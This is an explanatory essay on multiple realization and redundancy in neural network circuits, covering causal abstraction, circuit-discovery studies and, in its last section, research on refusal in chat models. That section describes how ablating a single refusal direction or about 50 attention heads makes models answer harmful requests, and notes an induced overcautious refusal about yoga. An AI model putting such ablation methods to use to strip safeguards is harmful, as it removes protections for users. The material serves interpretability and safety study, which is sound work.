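Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that two things are different realizations of a function only if they differ in the properties by which they perform it. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are the same realization, because both metals are suitable for pulling corks. Shapiro thought that this left defenders of multiple realization with a dilemma. Two things that share most of the relevant properties are not distinct realizations, but if they share few, hardly any generalisation will cover both, apart from "numbingly dull" ones such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

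In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro developed this idea into four conditions, which can be turned into questions about two sets of components. A pair of duplicate heads is the easy case. Sun and Toneva (2026) give a clear example of a pair of different algorithms in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They hand-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the sequence from 1 to 10. The other two look for duplicates, which is enough because ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no repeats must include them all.

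| Question | Two duplicate heads | Sorting and counting |
|---|---|---|
| Do both perform the same function? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they differ in kind on a description of how they work? | No, only in position | Yes |
| Do they perform the function by means of the properties in which they differ? | No | Yes |
| Is the difference more than the source of a difference in performance? | Does not arise | Yes, if they give the same answers |

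The last question rules out cases where two mechanisms differ only because their functions differ. Octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and focus light differently. Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that they also respond to different stimuli and at different speeds, so it is doubtful that they perform exactly the same function.

By these criteria, the duplicate heads are one realization that occurs twice, while sorting and counting are multiple realizations. Real components can be harder to classify. Some of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are near-duplicates of the name movers. Others attend equally to both names, and these could be doing the same job in a different way or doing a different job.

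Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes a similar dispute about ferrets. Experimenters redirected the animals' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could apparently still see. Sceptics reply that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Their vision may therefore differ too much from normal vision, and their rewired cortex too little from visual cortex, for this to be a case of multiple realization. Similarly, a backup that restores only part of a model's original output may not perform the same function.

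### Degeneracy in biological circuits

Biologists use the term degeneracy for different structures doing the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) distinguished it from redundancy, in which identical elements do the same job. The genetic code is degenerate because several three-letter sequences of DNA specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally also noted that degenerate elements, unlike exact copies, can do different things in other circumstances.

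In a 2004 study, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a small circuit that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Three types of neuron in the circuit fire in a fixed order. They varied the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the connections to create more than 20 million versions of the circuit. About 4 million, or 20%, produced a rhythm of the right general form. Some 450,000, or 2.2%, also matched real animals on 15 measures of timing and activity. Circuits with almost indistinguishable rhythms could have very different connection strengths.

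Whether this is multiple realization depends on how much detail we include when describing the circuits. The connection strengths help to produce the rhythm and can vary widely without changing it much, so by the four questions this seems to be multiple realization. In a less detailed description, all the successful circuits have the same three types of neuron connected in the same pattern, so they count as one mechanism with different settings. We can't tell from the simulations which description is better.

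The differences still matter when conditions change. Marder's group later warmed the circuits of real crabs and found that the rhythm kept its pattern over a wide range of temperatures, but at higher temperatures it broke down in different ways in different animals. Similarly, two models that refuse the same test prompts could fail under different attacks. If we called their circuits the same mechanism, we could safely use that to predict their ordinary behaviour, but not how they fail.

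### A state and its realizer as rival causes

Kim is also known for the exclusion problem, which resembles overdetermination but concerns levels of description. Suppose that a model represents a request as harmful, that head A's output realizes this representation, and that this output is enough to produce a refusal. Unless the refusal has two independent causes, the representation seems to have no causal role of its own. Kim used this reasoning to argue that mental states are causes only if they reduce to physical ones.

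A researcher can ablate head A and leave head C intact, or the reverse, but no experiment can remove the representation while leaving in place everything that realizes it. The representation and the head's output are therefore not redundant in the way that two heads can be, and the refusal is no more robust even if both count as causes. If A is the only head that can realize the representation, ablating A removes both its output and the representation.

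Stephen Yablo replied in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what made the difference and leave out the rest. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so it is better to say that it pecked because the triangle was red. James Woodward has put the point in terms of interventions, arguing that the best description of a cause is one on which changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect.

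Proportionality gives a fairly natural description of the four-component network. Let Q be the condition that at least one route is complete. The refusal depends on Q but not on any single component, so Q is the proportional cause. But researchers cannot tell from Q alone which components to monitor or protect. If both routes write the same vector to the residual stream, researchers can detect Q by reading that vector. If the routes have nothing in common before the refusal, Q is a disjunction like jade.

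The right level of explanation also depends on the effect being explained. Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that the higher-level state is the cause only if the effect would still have occurred with a slightly different realizer. Suppose {A,B} produces "I'm sorry" and {C,D} produces a lecture about safety. Q explains why the model refused, but only {A,B} explains why it apologised.

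### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Researchers need a test for whether two different networks, or two parts of one network, carry out the same algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction offers one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the algorithm H and the network L as causal models, in which each variable's value depends on others. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention i on the network,

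τ(run(L with i)) = run(H with ω(i))

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. *Constructive* abstraction also requires each variable in the algorithm to correspond to a separate group of components. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this is needed because the equation alone does not specify where in the network a variable is represented.

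Geiger and colleagues use an algorithm that compares two pairs of objects. B₁ records whether the first pair match, B₂ whether the second pair match, and the output is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. A small network can carry this out. With each input x₁ to x₄ equal to 0 or 1, its first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let d = h₁ + h₂ and e = h₃ + h₄, so that each is 0 if its pair match and 1 if they differ. The final output is

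y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

where 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". B₁ corresponds to the neurons {h₁,h₂} and B₂ to {h₃,h₄}.

An interchange intervention tests this correspondence by patching the network and the algorithm in parallel. In the base input (1,1,0,1), the first pair match and the second do not. Here d is 0 and e is 1, so y is 0.01 and the answer is "no". In another input, (0,1,0,0), the first pair differ, so h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. Copying these two activations into the base run changes d to 1, y to 0 and the answer to "yes". The matching swap in the algorithm also changes its answer to "yes", because B₁ and B₂ now both indicate that their pairs differ. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

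Causal abstraction allows one algorithm to have many realizers. Even in this network, (h₁,h₂) = (1,0) and (0,1) both realize "the first pair differ". Another network could make the comparison with different neurons and still have the same algorithm as an abstraction.

Redundancy complicates the test. Suppose the network had a second copy of h₁ and h₂, and the next layer used the larger of the two sums. Patching one copy could change "match" to "differ", but not "differ" to "match", because the other copy would still signal a difference. A researcher who matched B₁ with only one copy would see about half of these attempted changes fail and might reject the correct algorithm. Patching works in both directions only if the researcher matches B₁ with both copies together.

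Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this directly. Geiger and colleagues discuss one in which no direct match was found between groups of neurons and the algorithm's variables. A method called distributed alignment search found a match by first rotating the space of activations, using a rotation learned by gradient descent. The researcher swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, then reverses the rotation to return the result to the network.

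Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare two networks without identifying either one's algorithm. They create variants of each network that should still run the same algorithm as the original, then test whether a network's activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. The score is near 1 if neither is systematically closer and near 0 if the variant is always closer. For the list-checking transformers, scores averaged 0.43 between networks in the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

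They also tested the task of completing a sentence with the right name, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, they made the variants of these models by altering components outside the known circuit, assuming that those components do not matter for the task. A backup component that the known circuit omits would violate that assumption.

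### Can any algorithm be made to fit any network?

Rotation is only one way to translate activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without restrictions on the translation, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. (Like the interchange test, the theorem covers only interventions that use values from actual inputs.) Besides requiring the network to perform the task, the proof assumes that:

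- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart
- at every layer, some activations would produce each possible output
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Intuitively, a flexible enough translation can identify the input from the activations, map it to the value that the algorithm would give its variable, and set new activations that produce the required output. The translation then performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform. By this standard, a network that sorts would also count as one that looks for duplicates, and we could no longer distinguish one mechanism from two.

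The experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not perform the task. The algorithm for the name-completion task had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. A complex non-linear translation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. Linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

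One response is to allow only linear translations. This restriction has some justification, since many features of language models seem to be encoded linearly, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. But Sutter and colleagues point out that it builds into the test an assumption about how networks encode information. A linear translation would also miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly.

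Linear translations can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one on Pythia-1B, which handles ordinary agreement well, to find a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The translation still found a direction that appeared to carry out the rule. It had combined a direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects with an unrelated one that controls the verb, so changing the gender from masculine to feminine also pushed the verb towards the plural.

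The same study found a more plausible-looking translation in Llama-3.1-8B. It seemed to locate the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, and swapping that step's value changed the answer by ten, as expected. But removing the two dimensions that contained it only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The study notes that other components might have compensated for the removal. Better evidence against the translation is that the direction that distinguished inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement the two could be lined up.

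Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem but find it less damaging. They argue that if the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour, a complicated translation still specifies interventions that control the network in terms people understand, which they regard as a mark of a good causal explanation. They illustrate the drawback of such a translation with a second circuit for comparing pairs. D₁ computes whether the first pair match, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. A translation can recover the original algorithm by treating D₁ as B₁ and "D₁ equals D₂" as B₂. But to set B₁ to "differ", a researcher has to both change D₁ and replace the rule that D₂ follows. Ablating D₁ alone would not change the output, because D₁ has no connection to it.

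Many people would deny that this circuit runs the original algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trace that intuition to an interest in how a system will behave on new inputs. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces using a general idea of sameness should also be able to compare up and down arrows. An explanation that fits only the examples already tested does not support such a prediction. The name-completion experiments support this emphasis on generalisation, because the non-linear translation had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another.

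Testing whether translations generalise rules out some of them but does not single one out, since the parasitic translations also worked on held-out test examples. New examples of the same narrow task are a weaker test than new kinds of input. A researcher could align two refusal routes with one algorithm on requests about weapons, then apply the same translations to requests about fraud. If only one translation still worked, the claim that the routes share a mechanism would hold at most for requests about weapons.

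## Experiments on whether different circuits do the same thing

Two searches for the circuit behind one behaviour often return different circuits. The model may contain two mechanisms, or the searches may have found different parts of one, as when each keeps a different input edge of an OR gate. Researchers can't tell which from a list of edges, so they have to test what the circuits do. The results so far seem to conflict. In one study, circuits that looked different behaved almost identically, while in another, the circuits had little in common in either structure or behaviour.

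### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then looked for every explanation that meets the field's usual standards. They followed two strategies:

- **Circuit first.** List all possible circuits, run each one with the rest of the network removed, and keep those that make no errors. Then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with its activations and with the neurons that feed it.
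- **Algorithm first.** Start with a way of building XOR from simpler gates, such as "x₁ or x₂, but not both". Then look for neurons that correspond to the intermediate gates, and accept a match only if every interchange intervention succeeds.

The first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for the second strategy and found 159 perfect matches in total.

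Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Networks had fewer explanations when they had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, so a model trained on more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations.

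These counts include duplicates, so they do not show that the XOR network computes XOR in 45,543 different ways. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons run the algorithm. They also count every circuit that works, not only the minimal ones. By that standard, the four-component network has seven circuits for refusal but only two routes. The multiple interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss as duplicates, because they assign different gates to the same neurons.

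Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. A pragmatic one is to accept many explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Another is to require that an explanation also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. A third is to trust an explanation only when it passes several different kinds of test. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because a rival with one extra node is not obviously wrong. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions, so a unique explanation may be more than researchers can expect.

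### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so Bayat Makou and colleagues compared a sample. In their task, the input is five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model has to predict the target. Four conditions used words from different bands of frequency in the training data, and a fifth was a mixed control. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran the same automated search on three fresh samples per condition, which gave 75 circuits in total.

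Overlap here is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.80 and 0.39, but the gap was statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who compared only structure could have reported that the models process rare and common words differently.

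To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the condition the edges came from

The result is 1 if the added edges help equally in every condition, and near 0 if they are specialised. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010.

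Two other tests supported the same conclusion. In the four models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped activations between prompts from different bands in these models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as for prompts from the same band. They call this pattern "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised but do the same thing.

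### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the researcher leaves intact. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components and the circuit includes only one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps that one and ablates the other nine. Source-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the standard practice, keeps all ten because the head belongs to the circuit, so the score also reflects nine connections that are not in the circuit.

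The edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level, but 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. The gap between the two levels was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A researcher who measured only at the source level could find this common core almost complete, and would have little reason to notice that separate searches complete it with different edges.

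### A positive control and its limits

A test that never finds a difference between circuits is uninformative, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with a known difference. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven of ten transformers learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLP layers.

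| | Word frequency, five Pythia models | Two rules, six small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The same procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are cleanly separate, but it might miss a subtler division inside a large pretrained model.

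The main result does not rule out slight specialisation. The band-specific edges helped their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation left the larger models near chance, so there was little left to measure. Under mean ablation the advantage was not statistically significant, although transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4b dropped to 66%. By a separate calculation, the smallest advantage that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

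Whole circuits transferred better in one direction than in the other. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the rarer words scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the size difference disappeared and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency in that task was 94% to 99%.

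### 15,840 ways to analyse one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same software would report the same thing. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was naming the recipient of a drink. Mahale varied the search method, the type of ablation, the corrupted inputs, the metric for judging circuits, the threshold, the prompt template and the random seed, using only options from published software. One of the seven search methods crashed every time. The other six gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold.

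A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two of the 7,561 settings give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here n꜀ is the number of settings that give claim c, and N is the total number of settings. The flip rate was 73.2%, out of a maximum of about 89% for nine possible claims. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of settings, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Standardising the metric lowered the flip rate more than standardising any other choice, but only to 59.4%. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

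Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and Mahale's published counts imply that in about 47% of pairs one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. Such a pair cannot overlap by more than 4%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The two most common claims may therefore be compatible, because a ten-edge circuit in the late layers could be part of a 10,000-edge circuit that lies mostly in the early ones.

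Mahale reports that the flip rate falls to 27.5% among circuits of the same size, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of that size. When all sizes are pooled, random circuits have a lower flip rate than the circuits found by search (67.7% against 73.2%), but this is misleading, because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP layer and so always gives the same claim. The searches therefore find something real, but more than a quarter of same-size pairs still disagree.

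### Do the GPT-2 circuits behave alike?

Mahale also checked whether the circuits get the same examples right. Pairs agreed on 60% of examples, but two circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and that phantom specialization cannot explain the disagreement.

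This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The smallest circuits, about a third of the total, were right on only 51% of examples. If a correct answer means scoring the right name above the wrong one, as is usual for this task, these circuits were close to chance. Two circuits that answer at random will not agree beyond chance, whatever mechanism they came from. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a few errors, and ablation noise could easily change which examples they get wrong.

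A similar calculation suggests that kappa could also be low for the copying circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, these circuits were right about 88% of the time on their own band, so two of them would agree on about 79% of examples by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues report raw agreement of 78% to 93% across the four larger models, which may be little better than chance, even though those circuits passed the transfer and swapping tests. A kappa near zero shows that the circuits fail on different examples, but they could still share a mechanism.

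### A filing test for the EU AI Act

Mahale's claims are modelled on those a company might submit to a regulator. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation. The Act does not require circuits, but a provider might offer one as evidence.

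Mahale proposes that such evidence should count as "filable" only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of defensible settings that give the most common claim, and α is the tolerance for disagreement. The filer would list the defensible settings with a citation for each, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and calculate π* and the flip rate. The filer would then compare π* with the tolerance and report how many circuits each setting discarded, with pooled figures broken down by size. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The measured share was 41.1%. Even the vaguest claim addressed to an affected person, with only two possible values, reached just 72.9%.

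The test is practical because a regulator would not have to decide which analysis is right. But it measures whether the analyses agree, not whether they are correct. A program that gave the same vague statement for every circuit would pass perfectly, and so would methods that all made the same mistake. Circuits that can't do the task also count towards π*, so it would be sensible to require a minimum accuracy.

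### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs but kept the search method, the ablation and each model's threshold fixed. In every model above 70 million parameters, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Mahale varied the method, and the metrics set very different standards for keeping a circuit:

| Metric | Circuits kept | Discarded |
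|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

More than half of the surviving circuits passed the test of comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much the output changes when the circuit is removed. Sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore tests for something like a blocking set, such as {A,C} in the four-component network, and sufficiency tests for a sufficient set, such as {A,B}. Two analysts could report these different sets and both be correct, because they would be answering different questions.

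The circuit found also depends on the search method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two gradient-based methods to six tasks in five models. When the components were heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit, so many of the shared components seem to be general-purpose. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

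Methods also differ in how well their circuits work. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their analysis with EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, circuits of the same size as those from their main method reached only 2% to 15% accuracy in the four larger models. Mahale used methods from the same family. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that resampling the prompts gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.56 and an average error of 0.44. Some instability may therefore come from imprecise estimates rather than redundancy. In support of this, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG scores edges and got circuits with similar faithfulness that were at least as stable, and often more stable, when they resampled the data.

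The tasks themselves probably differ as well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several variants of each of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. For copying, circuits transferred in both directions in all 9 pairs of variants. For the name task, circuits transferred in both directions in only 3 of 21 pairs, in one direction in 14, and in neither direction in 4. Copying may be a more uniform task, so Bayat Makou and colleagues may have chosen one of the tasks where they were most likely to find a single mechanism.

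Wu and colleagues report that different sentence templates activate different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group had almost no overlap with the circuits for the other. They did not test whether a circuit from one group works on the other, and the copying study shows why that test is needed. Prompt wording can't explain much of Mahale's result, since standardising the template lowered the flip rate by less than one percentage point.

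Successful transfer doesn't prove that two tasks share a mechanism, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. This combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Almost all of the combined circuit's edges came from the circuits found on each task separately. A circuit that works on every kind of refusal prompt could likewise contain several refusal mechanisms.

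The copying study and Mahale's are compatible. The copying study is good evidence that these models do not switch between different copying mechanisms depending on word frequency. Mahale's study shows that what an analyst reports about a circuit depends heavily on how they found the circuit, but it does not establish that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for naming the recipient.

### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

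Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, come closer to testing for several mechanisms, using the same model and task as Mahale. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second, adding a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit got every example right when everything else in the model was set to zero. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms are active in the model at once.

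Their own results suggest, however, that the two circuits are not fully independent. When they removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%. Removing the first leaves all 1,193 edges that belong only to the second, so those edges cannot do the task without the 96 edges that the circuits share, unless something else left in the model interferes.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran the search 20 times and found only 11 edges common to all the circuits, which they take as evidence against a shared core. But those 11 edges alone got over 90% of examples right, and three of them got 86.7%. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer to a single head and on to the output. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With the head's other inputs set to zero, it may lower the logits of every name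 in the sentence, and the giver's name most because it appears twice. The circuit would then find the right answer by a shortcut, and its accuracy would be weak evidence of how the intact model works.

In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is the two-out-of-three pattern, which researchers can't detect by ablating one edge at a time. When the researchers excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They succeeded when they searched separately on sentences with each order of the names, which again suggests that "the task" may be more than one task.

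The objective also affected how much circuits overlapped. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between circuits was 0.06 when a circuit only had to choose the right name, but 0.34 when it had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. The copying study used the stricter kind of objective. A looser objective probably allows more circuits that do the task differently from the model.

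### An experiment that could decide

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might differ. The search may be noisy, several small circuits may describe the same computation equally well, or the model may contain independent pathways. They point out that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits would give evidence specifically for independent pathways.

Such an experiment would start with two low-overlap circuits for the same prompts, similar in size and found under the same ablation and accuracy standard. Let S be the components they share. Let A and B be the early and late parts found only in the first circuit, and C and D the early and late parts found only in the second. There are three main possibilities:

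- **Idle extras.** The shared part does the work, and A to D are search noise: R = S
- **Interchangeable parts.** The model follows one sequence of steps and has two copies of some of them: R = S ∧ (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ D)
- **Separate routes.** Each early part works only with its own late part: R = S ∧ ((A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D))

Ablating one circuit's exclusive parts cannot distinguish these. Ablating the early part of one circuit together with the late part of the other can:

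| Ablated in the full model | Idle extras | Interchangeable parts | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Behaviour persists | Persists | Persists |
| C and D | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| A and D | Persists | Persists | Stops |
| A, B, C and D | Persists | Stops | Stops |

If the behaviour survives the third ablation but not the fourth, the two searches sampled one mechanism in different ways. If the third ablation stops the behaviour, the model has two routes to it.

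The experiment needs several controls. In the last row, a third route could sustain the behaviour and make A to D appear to have no effect, so researchers should also check whether S alone is enough to produce the behaviour. They should freeze any suspected backups and compare the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size. They should run the tests separately for each prompt template, since mixing templates could hide two mechanisms inside S. With a dozen candidate components, they could measure every subset, as Yavuz did for neurons, and read all four rows from the same table.

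Two separate routes might still be copies of one mechanism. To find out, researchers would have to swap activations between them on new kinds of input.

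## Refusal and emergent misalignment as test cases

Most experiments on refusal remove directions from the residual stream rather than circuits, but the same logic applies. If removing a set of directions stops refusal, that set is a blocking set. A removal can be evidence of redundancy only if the model still refuses afterwards.

### One direction

The standard way to find a refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues. They ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations:

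r = (average of x over harmful prompts) − (average of x over harmless prompts)

Here x is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. They computed r at every layer for each chat-template token after the instruction, and kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts while changing little else. They suppressed refusal in the 13 models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, by removing the chosen direction at every layer and position. Adding it at a single layer was enough to induce refusal. Gemma 7B, for example, then declined to describe the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

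Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" here means that the direction is a blocking set with one member, so every sufficient set includes it on the prompts where ablating it stopped refusal. "Sufficient" has a weaker meaning than in the logic of sufficient sets, because the researchers added the direction to an otherwise intact model. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that it could produce a refusal with the other components ablated.

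The result is also compatible with redundancy upstream. Suppose that in the four-component network B and D both write the same vector to the residual stream. Ablating either route alone leaves refusal intact, but removing the vector stops it. Removing a direction at every layer would also cancel the output of any backup that writes to it later. A model can therefore have many interchangeable heads and still depend on the single direction they share.

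### The heads and features behind the direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the attention heads of four chat models by how strongly each head's output lay along the refusal direction, then ablated growing numbers of the top-ranked heads. Harmful answers to 50 test prompts became much more common. In one example, Llama-3 refused a harmful request with all 1,024 heads intact but answered it after 50 were ablated. Many of the top-ranked heads were the same for every prompt.

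Huang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on too few heads. The 50 heads form a blocking set in that example, but ablating them together doesn't show how they are organised. They could form one route that needs most of them, or five separate routes of ten heads each. In the earlier patching experiment from *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, none of the 15 heads tested could by itself flip the refusal of a harmful request. Many heads adding to one shared signal would explain both results. To test for separate routes, researchers would have to restore the 50 heads in groups and see which groups bring refusal back.

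The measurements also become unreliable when researchers ablate many heads. In one model, Qwen, the share of replies apologising for not understanding the request rose from 4% with 100 heads ablated to 46% with 200. A test that counts apologies as refusals would wrongly suggest that safety had recovered, because the model was only becoming less able to interpret requests.

To spread safety behaviour across more attention heads, Huang and colleagues propose switching off heads at random during training, so that the model can't rely on any small group. They scale up the remaining heads to keep the average output the same. After this training, ablating the top-ranked heads did less damage, and the models resisted attacks better. Apparently, more heads now had to be ablated to disable refusal. But if the additional heads write to the same direction, removing that direction would still disable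 it.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report something closer to a backup mechanism for refusal. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. For 861 harmful prompts, they looked for sets of features whose removal stops refusal. Removing the sets they found stopped refusal on about 70% of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the same number of random active features had almost no effect.

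Many features in these sets were inactive on the prompt in question, so removing them should have made no difference. Yet when Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active features, the success rates fell to about 43% and 12%. On the remaining prompts, refusal stopped only when the inactive features were also removed, which is the pattern expected of preemption.

These features may not be a backup for refusal, at least in Llama. When Prakash and colleagues removed the active features, 74% of the dormant ones came on at chat-template tokens, and about 97% of those did so at the token that marks the start of the text. In a transformer, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the features that came on at the first token were responding to the ablation and not to the user's request. In Gemma, the dormant features came on at a wider range of tokens, so this objection is weaker.

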